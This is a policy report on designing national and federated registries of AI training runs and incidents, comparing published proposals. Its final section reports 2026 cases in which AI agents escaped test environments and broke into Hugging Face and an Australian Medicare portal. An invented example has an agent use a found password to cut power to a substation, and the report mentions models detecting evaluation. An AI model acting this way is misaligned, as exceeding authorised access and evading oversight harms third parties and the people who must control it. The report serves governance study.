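# Federated and centralised designs for national registries of AI training runs and incidents

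## What AI registries record and how national registers can be joined

An AI registry is an official set of records about AI models and what they do in use. Governments have begun to record training runs and incidents. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and regulators usually measure it by its total number of arithmetic operations. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what anyone authorised. Each authority keeps its own register, but the companies it oversees may train a model in one country and sell it in many others. Governments could put all their full records in one database (a centralised, or pooled, design) or keep them in separate registers that answer one another's queries under agreed rules (a federated design).

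Existing registers differ widely. The research group Convergence Analysis compared them in a 2024 review. China announced rules in 2021 that require companies to file the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment for algorithms that can sway public opinion, and later extended the rules to generative AI. The European Union planned a database of "high-risk" systems that amounts to little more than a contact directory. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, asked for reports on very large training runs. Software developers also use "model registry" for something unrelated, a private database for tracking versions of their own models.

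### A training-run record

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that each government keep a national registry of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before releasing it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. An entry for an invented company and model, with most of the fields they recommend, might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
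|---|---|
| Operator | Ostrel Systems, country A, with a named contact |
| Model | Tern-2, weights not released |
| Training dates | 3 February to 9 April 2026 |
| Training operations | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Size | 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) |
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text, code and licensed books |
| Hardware | 16,000 AI chips: 10,000 in country A, 6,000 rented in country C |
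| Safety tests | Methods and results, including tests of hacking ability |
| Security | How Ostrel guards the model's weights against theft |

The number of operations matters most to regulators. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares two ways officials can estimate it. The parameter-based method starts from the size of the model and its data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, which for Tern-2 gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the run used and the running time. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run used 40% of that for 65 days, the result is again about 3.6 × 10^25. But officials in country A can inspect only the 10,000 chips in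 their own country, which account for about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. They depend on country C for information about the rest.

The same figure determines whether a record exists. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while the 2023 US order's threshold was 10^26, so Tern-2 would have been covered by the EU rule but not the US one.

A register may also hold much less than the full table. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* guide to the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The developer keeps most of the technical detail. Under the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, it hands over the items meant for authorities only when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, asks for them and states a legal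 basis and a purpose. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The full record may therefore be held by the developer, which has the most reason to make it look better, even before two registers exchange anything.

### An incident record

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, lists nine items for a report on a serious incident. Here they are for an invented accident involving an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself:

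| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Start and end | 14 September 2026, 02:10 to 08:25 |
| Harm | 40,000 households in country B lost power; one patient died |
| Chain of events | An electricity company's agent, authorised only to draft maintenance plans, found a stored password and switched off a substation |
| Model | Tern-2 |
| Evidence of the model's role | The agent's log of commands |
| Response | The company withdrew the agent's access |
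| Advice to authorities | Warn other grid companies that use Tern-2 |
| Root cause | Not yet known |
| Related patterns | Two similar attempts in August, which a password check blocked |

An incident record changes for months after it is created. Under the code, the initial report covers the first seven items, updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. If an official in another country copied the record when it held only the initial report, the copy would lack the root cause, which is probably the most useful part.

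Reporting forms also differ in which fields they require. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as a basis for reporting across countries. Only seven are mandatory, including the title, description, severity and type of harm. The name of the AI system, the developer and the country are optional. A report on the substation could therefore meet the requirements without naming Tern-2, and a search by model name would miss it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is stricter about how an agent failed. It makes those fields compulsory and marks them as missing where the evidence does not support an answer.

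The registers' forms reflect different definitions of an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define an incident by harm that has occurred, while California's law also covers some deceptive behaviour by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe before anyone is hurt. The OECD has a separate category, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both. Suppose the password check had also stopped the agent in September. That near miss would belong in some registers but not others, so an official who searched a foreign register and found nothing could not tell whether nothing had happened or the law there did not count it. Registers that exchange records therefore need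 a common schema, which is an agreed set of fields and definitions.

### Why an authority needs a record from abroad

Investigators in country B are looking into a patient's death. They have a log of commands, but not the results of Ostrel's safety tests on Tern-2 or a list of the model's known weaknesses, because Ostrel registered it in country A. This gap could become common if countries adopt McKernon and colleagues' suggestion to recognise one another's registrations, so that a developer files once and satisfies several governments. This would save the developer work, but country B would have no record of its own for a model that runs part of its electricity grid.

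They also want business customers to check that a model is registered before using it. The electricity company would have to consult a foreign register to do this, but a hit/no-hit query, which reveals only whether a matching record exists, would be enough.

Officials in country A also need records from abroad. They oversee Ostrel but may never hear of an accident in country B, and similar accidents in four countries can suggest a defect when one alone would look like bad luck. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a policy organisation, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that companies could investigate root causes if they saw several incidents together. She was discussing a single American database, but her argument applies equally between countries.

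### Four ways to join registers

In a pooled database, officials in country B enter the substation report in a system that one administrator runs for all the participating countries. The administrator holds the full record. Officials in other countries can read it alongside Ostrel's entry for the training run as soon as their access rights allow. An analyst can also search the whole database for patterns that nobody had thought to ask about. The rules would normally let only country B amend its report, but the administrator's technical staff could still alter any record. The other countries therefore have to trust the staff or insist on a log of changes that the staff cannot edit.

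Where registers query one another, the report stays in country B, and only country B can change the original. An official in country A sends a question, such as whether country B has any record of an incident involving Tern-2 since August. Country B checks who is asking and why, then decides case by case whether to send a yes or no, part of the record, or all of it. An official who does not know where an accident happened has to query every register. If each pair of registers needs its own agreement and connection, 27 registers need 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 of each. A common protocol removes most of that work if every country adopts it.

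A shared index shows officials which country to ask for a report. Country B keeps the report and sends a central list a short entry: Tern-2, September 2026, loss of power, record in country B. An official in country A looks up Tern-2, finds the entry and asks country B for the rest. All participants can read the index, but only country B can change the full record or decide who reads it. Whoever runs the index can change or delete the entry, and a report without an entry is very hard to find, even if it is intact in country B. The index alone also reveals how many incidents are listed for each developer, which would interest that developer's competitors. The index works only if both countries identify the model in the same way, which an optional name field does not guarantee.

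With a single entry point, the electricity company files its report once, on one portal, which forwards it to every authority entitled to receive it: country B's energy regulator, its AI register, and perhaps the AI register in country A. Each recipient then works from its own full copy and can change it, so the copies diverge unless corrections also go through the portal. The portal may keep a copy too, which makes it a pooled database. California has part of such a system. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. A full single entry point would also forward the reports, either to one pooled database or to many separate registers.

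### The word "federated"

Writers on AI incidents use "federated" to mean quite different things. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a federated framework as a centralised one in which a single government authority sets minimum requirements that other agencies and organisations adapt. A pooled database could meet that definition. Dixon and Frase were concerned about comparability. They had found two public databases that tried to collect AI incidents of every kind, but the two classified harm so differently that researchers could not easily compare them. This is a good argument for a common schema, but it does not determine where the records should be kept.

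McGregor (2026) uses "federated" more loosely in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He founded the AI Incident Database, one of the two databases that Dixon and Frase examined, hoping for a "federated ecosystem" in which companies and governments would each collect and share incident data. He writes that, eight years later, this ecosystem has not materialised as hoped.

Here, a design is federated when the full records stay in separate registers that can query one another, either directly or through a shared index. Each national registry that McKernon and colleagues propose is a centralised database within its own country, but such registries could still be joined in a federation.

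### Four threats to a joined registry

Security engineers judge a store of records by three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read a record. Integrity means nobody can alter or delete a record without permission. Availability means people with permission can get a record when they need it.

An operator can deceive its register without violating any of the three. If Ostrel falsely declares 0.9 × 10^25 operations for Tern-2, the register will store that figure safely and return it promptly to everyone entitled to see it. Only a second source, such as country C's record of the rented chips, can show that the figure is false. Ostrel might also leave the run out, divide it into smaller ones or register in whichever country requires the least information. Companies also have a motive to keep quiet about incidents. McGregor points out that a written account of harm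 may have to be handed to the other side in a lawsuit, so the people who best understand a failure have a reason not to write it down.

A state that shields its own firms mostly threatens the availability of records. Country A might regard Ostrel as a national asset and answer a query about Tern-2 slowly, partially or with a false "no hit". A pool makes it harder to withhold a record once it is entered, but country A can still decline to enter it.

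A rival who reads records it should not see may be a competing company or another government, and may have a valid login. A competitor could learn from the Tern-2 table how much hardware and data Ostrel needed. McKernon and colleagues warn that records can contain trade secrets, as well as training techniques that would help less careful developers build dangerous models. Queries also leak information. If country A asks about Tern-2 every week, country B learns that country A is worried about it.

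An intruder can steal records, alter them or make them unavailable. In a pooled design, one successful break-in may expose every country's records. A federated design has more places to attack, but each holds fewer records, and the easiest way in is through the register with the weakest security. A login stolen there might also let the intruder send queries that every other register would accept as genuine.

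## Three published designs for AI registers

Researchers have published at least three detailed plans for AI registers. One would put records of the most capable models in a central database in each country. Another would leave the registers with national authorities and link them through shared identification codes. A third, for India, would give each industry's regulator its own incident database and send anonymised copies to a central institute.

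### A central registry in each country

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. The paper proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The model would stay with the developer. The minimum penalty for a deceptive filing would be removal from the registry. Since nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model, removal would end the developer's sales in that country.

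Hadfield then helped write the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, which turns the idea into rules about who registers, when and how accurately. As an example, they suggest registering any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- 10^26 training operations or more
- 10^14 tokens of training data or more
- 10^12 parameters or more in use while the model runs
- 10^23 training operations or more, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biology or cyberattacks, or if someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier

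Tern-2, the invented model from the substation accident, falls below the first three thresholds, with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and 4 × 10^11 parameters. Ostrel would have to register it only if someone showed that it made hacking easier, for example. The best evidence would usually come from Ostrel's own tests. Developers would have to share the results of any tests they had run, but the proposal does not require any particular test, so Ostrel could avoid registering Tern-2 by not testing it thoroughly.

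McKernon and colleagues expected governments to keep revising these numbers. They cited estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 two years later, far below the threshold.

Developers must register a model by the time they release it, which may be months after training. The paper accepts that a model can cause harm earlier, for example if it leaks or if its developer loses control of it during testing, but says that earlier registration would need much more government infrastructure and more cooperation from companies. A model that a company uses only internally would never enter the registry, which is a serious gap if governments want a record of training runs.

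New versions of a registered model would usually need only a short notice. Developers would have to file a full entry when a version exceeded the previous maximum in its "family" by about 20% in size, training operations or data, or did markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family to save paperwork, every model in a family would have to meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them.

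The proposal also sets margins of error. The declared number of operations should be within 10% of an independent estimate, and the number of tokens within 5% of the true figure. The 10% margin is large near a threshold, because a developer could declare a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations as 0.95 × 10^26, which is within the margin but below the threshold.

The registry would protect trade secrets partly by not collecting them. Developers would not have to give the sources of their training data, the exact design of the model or the location of their data centres. The authors worry that saboteurs could use the locations, and they cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management as a reason to doubt that governments can keep such information safe. As a result, Ostrel would not have to report how its chips were split between countries A and C, which officials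 needed to know to check the size of the run. Ostrel would have to name any cloud company that hosts the finished model, but that may not be the company that rented Ostrel chips for training.

Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could use a portal to check whether a model had an entry, and developers would receive a digital certificate to show their customers. Governments could fine a developer a share of its annual turnover, but the main pressure would come from business customers, who would also face fines for using an unregistered model. The paper compares this to the American rule that pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner.

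This would work fairly well against a developer that does not register. Hadfield and colleagues expected that nearly everyone who complied would mean no harm, and that avoiding such a light duty would attract law enforcement's attention. A developer that registers and lies is harder to spot, because its certificate proves only that an entry exists. McKernon and colleagues say a registry might eventually make government audits possible, so at first officials would mostly have to take the figures on trust.

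### National registers with shared identifiers

In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (first posted in 2023 and later updated with sources from as late as December 2025), Buckley, Byrne and colleagues do not think a single global AI law is viable and would centralise only the technical groundwork. A "Global AI Technical Foundation", funded and governed by national authorities, would maintain a data model (an agreed description of the fields and how they relate) and a system of identifiers. In each country, an "AI Office" would keep the register and decide which products to cover, which fields to make compulsory and what the public could see.

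The identifiers would be modelled on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and financial regulators use to tell companies apart. A central foundation sets the rules and accredits local organisations, which check each company's details and issue its code. The foundation publishes all the entries in one open list. Two reports that use the same code can then be matched to the same company, even if they spell its name differently.

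Buckley and colleagues would give codes to AI products as well as to companies. Country A could issue a code for Tern-2, and country B could include it in the report on the substation. Officials searching for that code would find the report even if the electricity company had called the model something else. The data model would also trace products through their suppliers. The electricity company may have bought its agent from a firm that built it on Tern-2, and if nobody recorded that link, the report would carry only the agent's code and a search for Tern-2 would miss it.

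The LEI is a good precedent for a shared index. It is a weaker one for exchanging full records, because an LEI entry contains little that a company wants to hide, so the foundation can publish the whole list. An AI register contains much more sensitive material. Buckley and colleagues say registers can share "key information", but they do not explain how one register would query another or on what grounds the other could refuse.

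Their model for the fields is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format for company accounts. An international consortium maintains the format, and authorities in each country write a dictionary of labels that fits local accounting rules. Companies label each figure so that software can find the revenue in thousands of filings. AI registers could likewise share a label for training operations while country B added a field for households without power. Analysts could compare the shared fields across countries. But if several countries each invented their own field for power cuts, the results would be hard to add up.

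Much of each register would consist of test results. The paper shows the same hiring software in three imaginary registers, under the same code but with different tests, because each AI Office has different priorities. One register shows how much an applicant's race affects the outcome. An AI Office could run many tests automatically, by sending questions to the product and scoring its answers, and publish the scores. Buckley and colleagues hope companies would compete for good scores, as carmakers do for crash-test ratings. They report that carmakers brought anti-lock brakes to the testers well before regulators made them compulsory.

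Buckley and colleagues expect companies to be honest mainly because customers and investors would punish cheating. They cite Volkswagen, whose emissions scandal hurt its standing with investors. But Volkswagen's cars had passed official tests for years before anyone exposed the software that detected when they were being tested. The paper also proposes technical safeguards. AI Offices would keep some test questions secret, run tests on machines with no outside connection, and record how often a model seems to detect that it is being tested.

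These safeguards protect only the scores. The automated tests examine just a model's inputs and outputs, which cannot show how many operations went into training it. Officials would still depend on the developer for that number unless they had evidence from chips or cloud companies.

If an AI Office allowed it, outsiders could attach reports of misuse and court cases to a product's entry in the register without the developer's help. This would make it harder for a developer to keep a publicly known accident out of the register. But outsiders rarely have the logs needed to explain a failure, and a competitor could file a misleading report, so someone would have to check the submissions.

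### Sector databases in India

India has no general AI law and leaves most AI regulation to the regulators of each industry. In *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2026) propose an incident system with separate databases for different sectors. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications. The telecoms regulator or the department's technical arm, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), would keep the database for phone and data networks. The Reserve Bank of India could keep the one for finance, and an AI Safety Institute could keep a general one.

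Each regulator would use its existing legal powers to make companies report serious incidents, and would invite voluntary reports of smaller ones. All the regulators' databases would have to use one national schema. The institute would collect anonymised copies of the records, look for patterns across industries and pass its findings to policymakers and developers. The design is federated because the full records would stay with the regulators, and only the anonymised copies would be pooled.

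The pool's usefulness depends on what the regulators remove. Suppose a bank and a mobile network both report that an agent built on Tern-2 used a password it had found. The institute would see the connection only if the anonymised copies still named the model. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes hiding personal data, business secrets and the identity of whoever reported. That might allow the model's name to remain. But in a market with only a few large networks, the date and place of an outage could be enough to identify the company.

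Agarwal and Nene reject a single database, arguing that highly visible subjects such as driverless cars and social media crowd out general ones, while telecoms and energy incidents go severely underreported. Their telecoms paper describes how this happens. Two of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (a repository of AI incidents and controversies), accept public submissions, and a large proportion of their entries concern social media or bias against particular groups. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. A small group of people and a few Western newspapers supply a disproportionate share of reports, and North America and Europe dominate the data.

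The skew probably has more to do with how these databases collect reports than with how many subjects they cover. None of them can include a network fault that a company keeps to itself. A telecoms database that relied on newspapers would miss it too, while a general database with compulsory reporting could include it. Someone who can filter by industry can also find ten reports about phone networks among a thousand about cars. The car reports might crowd out the others where human editors have to review every report, as at the AI Incident Database, but a government could hire more editors.

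The same proposal's better argument for sector regulators is that they understand the equipment and already have legal power over the companies. A telecoms regulator would know which faults in the core of a network are dangerous, and could require licensed operators to report them. That supports having regulators collect and check reports, but it does not show that each of them needs a separate database, because they could all enter their reports in one.

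The common schema would need agreed definitions as well as field names. In their telecoms paper, Agarwal and Nene point out that the EU's AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is serious and irreversible. The OECD's definition has no such condition. Power came back in country B after about six hours, so if the patient had survived, the accident might have counted under the OECD's definition but not under the Act. Agarwal and Nene's own definition for telecoms is wider and includes biased or unpredictable decisions by network software.

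Agarwal and Nene say that the design will succeed only where regulators and standards bodies are mature and have enough technical and administrative capacity. Elsewhere, spreading the work among many agencies could make coordination worse. They suggest first trying the design in a regulatory sandbox, where officials can test rules before making them binding. They also imagine a worldwide version in which national telecoms databases would send anonymised records to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. That would be harder to set up because nobody can order every country to use one schema, as the Indian government can order its own regulators to do.

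The plan relies on legal duties, agreed procedures for verifying incidents and, in the telecoms paper, penalties for companies that fail to report. This assumes that a regulator can find out what a company has left out of its reports. It would hear about a large outage from customers, but would be much less likely to hear about software that quietly gave some districts worse service. Even an honest network operator may not know why a model it bought failed.

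### What India has built

India has made the most progress on the common schema. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) described a draft standard from TEC that covered telecom outages, power grid failures and security breaches. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, reports would give an incident's cause, location and severity, and TEC planned to start with telecoms and extend the standard to other industries. TEC had released the standard by December 2025 (Bansal, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*, 2025). Agarwal and Nene say TEC based it on their earlier work, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

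A standard sets out how companies should record an incident but does not by itself require them to report it. Digital Watch described a draft that encouraged self-regulation and avoided heavy compliance burdens, whereas Agarwal and Nene's design depends on regulators making reports of serious incidents compulsory.

India has also taken the schema to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where progress is slow. *Proposal for a new work item* (ITU, 2025) contains a first draft for incident databases in broadband cable networks. The ITU's entry for *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* gives July 2026 as the target for completion. India's telecoms department was still proposing changes on 20 June (ITU, 2026).

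It is less clear where India will keep the records. In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser recommended a national database that would take reports from public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society, Aryan reports in *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (2026). The Tribune reports in *India unveils techno-legal AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk* that the database would draw on the OECD monitor but be adapted to India's industries and institutions. This sounds closer to the single database that Agarwal and Nene argued against. Their plan and the national database could still be compatible if the database took its records from the sector regulators. If it relied mostly on what researchers and campaigners could see, it would probably have the same skew as the existing collections.

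The institutions are partly in place. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), from the government's press office, lists a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute among the recommended bodies. The electronics ministry set up a coordinating group in April 2026 and has also formed the expert committee, according to Mint's *AI governance*. The institute's status is less clear. Digital Watch mentioned its recent launch, but Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article published on 1 October, argued that the country still needed one. None of these accounts describes a sector database receiving reports or a central body combining them. India has not yet tested the federated part of the design.

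### The AI Incident Database and the fear of lawsuits

The AI Incident Database project has been trying to persuade others to share for much longer. McGregor began work on the database in late 2018, modelling it on aviation's shared accident records. He later helped found an organisation to run it, which he named the Responsible AI Collaborative to signal that companies and governments were supposed to contribute too.

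They mostly have not, but the database has influenced how others describe incidents. Organisations seem much more willing to agree on a reporting form than to fill it in. McGregor says that the database helped form the basis of the OECD's 29-field common reporting framework, and that the framework led to work on incident standards at two standards bodies, ETSI in Europe and the International Organization for Standardization. There is still demand for more formats. TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way to Report AI* describes a campaign for a common way to report accidents involving agents.

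McGregor blames companies' fear that their own reports will become evidence in lawsuits. He thinks this risk is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies collect complaints, bug reports and lists of flaws in their models, but they avoid calling them incidents.

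He also thinks governments will meet more resistance to collecting evidence of harm than to collecting information about security flaws. Most people accept that sharing information about flaws helps everyone, but evidence of harm can increase what powerful companies owe in damages. He advises governments to start with security incidents, label them clearly as security incidents and expand later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary steps.

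The two kinds may be hard to keep apart. A security team, for example, could call the substation accident a break-in because the agent used a password without permission, while a safety regulator could call it a malfunction because there was no human attacker.

McGregor's explanation deserves weight because he has talked to governments and researchers on six continents. But it is one person's explanation, and he does not compare countries where companies face more legal risk with countries where they face less. In their telecoms paper, Agarwal and Nene list fear of legal consequences alongside many other barriers that legal protection would not remove, including cost, a shortage of trained staff, damage to a company's reputation and the suspicion that competitors will learn from shared reports without contributing any.

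None of the three designs fully answers the fear of lawsuits. McKernon and colleagues mostly avoid it. Their registry would keep entries hidden from competitors and the public, but a court could still order Ostrel to produce its own copy. This hardly matters for most fields, such as a model's parameter count, because they would not help anyone win damages. Test results are riskier, since they may show that Ostrel knew about a weakness before the accident. McKernon and colleagues note that revealing the sources of training data can expose developers to lawsuits, and they leave that field out for now. They add that the registry might not hold incident reports, though officials could link it to a database that did.

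Buckley and colleagues would let outsiders report what a company withholds. They also think liability can encourage openness, and expect companies to gather evidence that their products are safe because the EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts some of the burden of proof to them. The directive plausibly gives companies a reason to record good test scores, but it gives them much less reason to record why a product failed.

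Agarwal and Nene come closest to an answer in the telecoms paper, where they suggest protecting companies from liability when they report in good faith and hiding the identity of those who report. But they do not say whether the protection would cover only fines from the regulator or also lawsuits by customers. The difference matters because a regulator can often promise not to impose a fine, but blocking a private lawsuit usually takes a law.

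Protection also weakens when a report crosses a border. Country B might promise the electricity company that nobody can use its report in court, but if officials then send the report to country A, a judge there may not feel bound by that promise. The company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible. In a federated design, country B could withhold the full report until country A offered the same protection. In the meantime, it could answer only hit/no-hit queries, or answer specific questions without sending the file, much as competing American health plans do with drug safety data. In a pooled design, all the countries would have to agree on the protection before the company could safely file anything.

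Too much protection would be unfair to the dead patient's family, who may need the evidence to win their case. One compromise would be to keep the company's report out of court but let the family obtain the agent's log of commands. The family could then prove what the agent did, and the company could tell the regulator why it happened without that explanation being used against it in court.

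## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and reporting across borders

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI notified the European Commission, but officials in California, its home state, said their law did not require a report. Over the next few months, OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and outside researchers disclosed many similar cases. In one case, OpenAI took almost three months to tell an Australian agency that an AI agent had broken into the agency's website. The cases show what separate reporting systems caught and how much a shared database could have added.

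### Who learned of the breach, and when

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) cover the first week. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* and CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* report what EU officials knew. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, covered events in California.

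| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Duty to report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in and that it has told law enforcement | None specific to AI | The Record |
| Before 21 July | OpenAI tells the European Commission | The EU's AI Act, if it applied | CNA |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | None | Axios |
| 23 July | The Commission confirms that it has OpenAI's notice | None | Swissinfo |
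| 10 August | California's emergency office tells legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" | SB 53, the state's AI safety law | Mission Local |
| Late August | Outside researchers publish a review that OpenAI had allowed | None | Mission Local |

For five days after its announcement, Hugging Face knew what the agent had done but not whose it was, so it could not name a suspect in its complaint to the police. OpenAI then said the agent was its own. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public. The officials gave no dates, so it is unclear whether the Commission knew the agent was OpenAI's while Hugging Face was still trying to find out.

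OpenAI could perhaps have given warning earlier. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the failure. Their report therefore doesn't establish what OpenAI knew and when, which a regulator would need to determine whether an incident report was late.

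Outside researchers uncovered two earlier cases. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as their own noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In the other case, researchers say OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

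It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. A Commission spokesman said on 7 September that an incident report had arrived, but would not say when. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. Euractiv may have relied on an older statement, or the report may have arrived only after the researchers published. A foreign authority could have settled this with a hit/no-hit query if the Commission had accepted such queries.

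The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database built from news reports, has at least two entries for the Hugging Face breach. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the agents stole no customer data. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and listed the copying of data among the harms. Both summaries are machine-generated. An analyst who counted entries would count the breach twice, so even a pooled database needs a common identifier for each incident.

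The EU AI Office eventually sought more information than OpenAI had volunteered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found both companies' documents insufficient and sent them requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Anthropic's case involved a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had held enforcement powers only since 2 August, so it could not have compelled an answer when OpenAI first gave notice in July.

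### The Australian case

The delays are easiest to measure in Australia, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct events. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

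OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
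| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first figure is a maximum, since OpenAI had recorded the incident "by" 12 August and may have found it earlier. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later apologised, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing the investigation.

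The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and noticed the email after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day. The minister responsible conceded that the agency could handle the inbox better, but said it also attracts hoaxes. Australia has since set up a taskforce to review how it responds to such incidents, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

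### What the rules require

The reporting rules differ more in what they count as an incident than in their deadlines. Fischer and Presta compare most of these rules. The EU wording is in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes the new American demand.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
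|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" with a general-purpose model that carries systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
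| White House demand, October 2026 | An incident involving the developer's model | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design |

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rule covered the Hugging Face breach, and the dispute is partly about harm. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably involved none of these. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

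The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that this exemption probably put the breach outside the reporting duty, since OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He adds that the gap would recur because the most demanding tests normally happen before release. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how to treat a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

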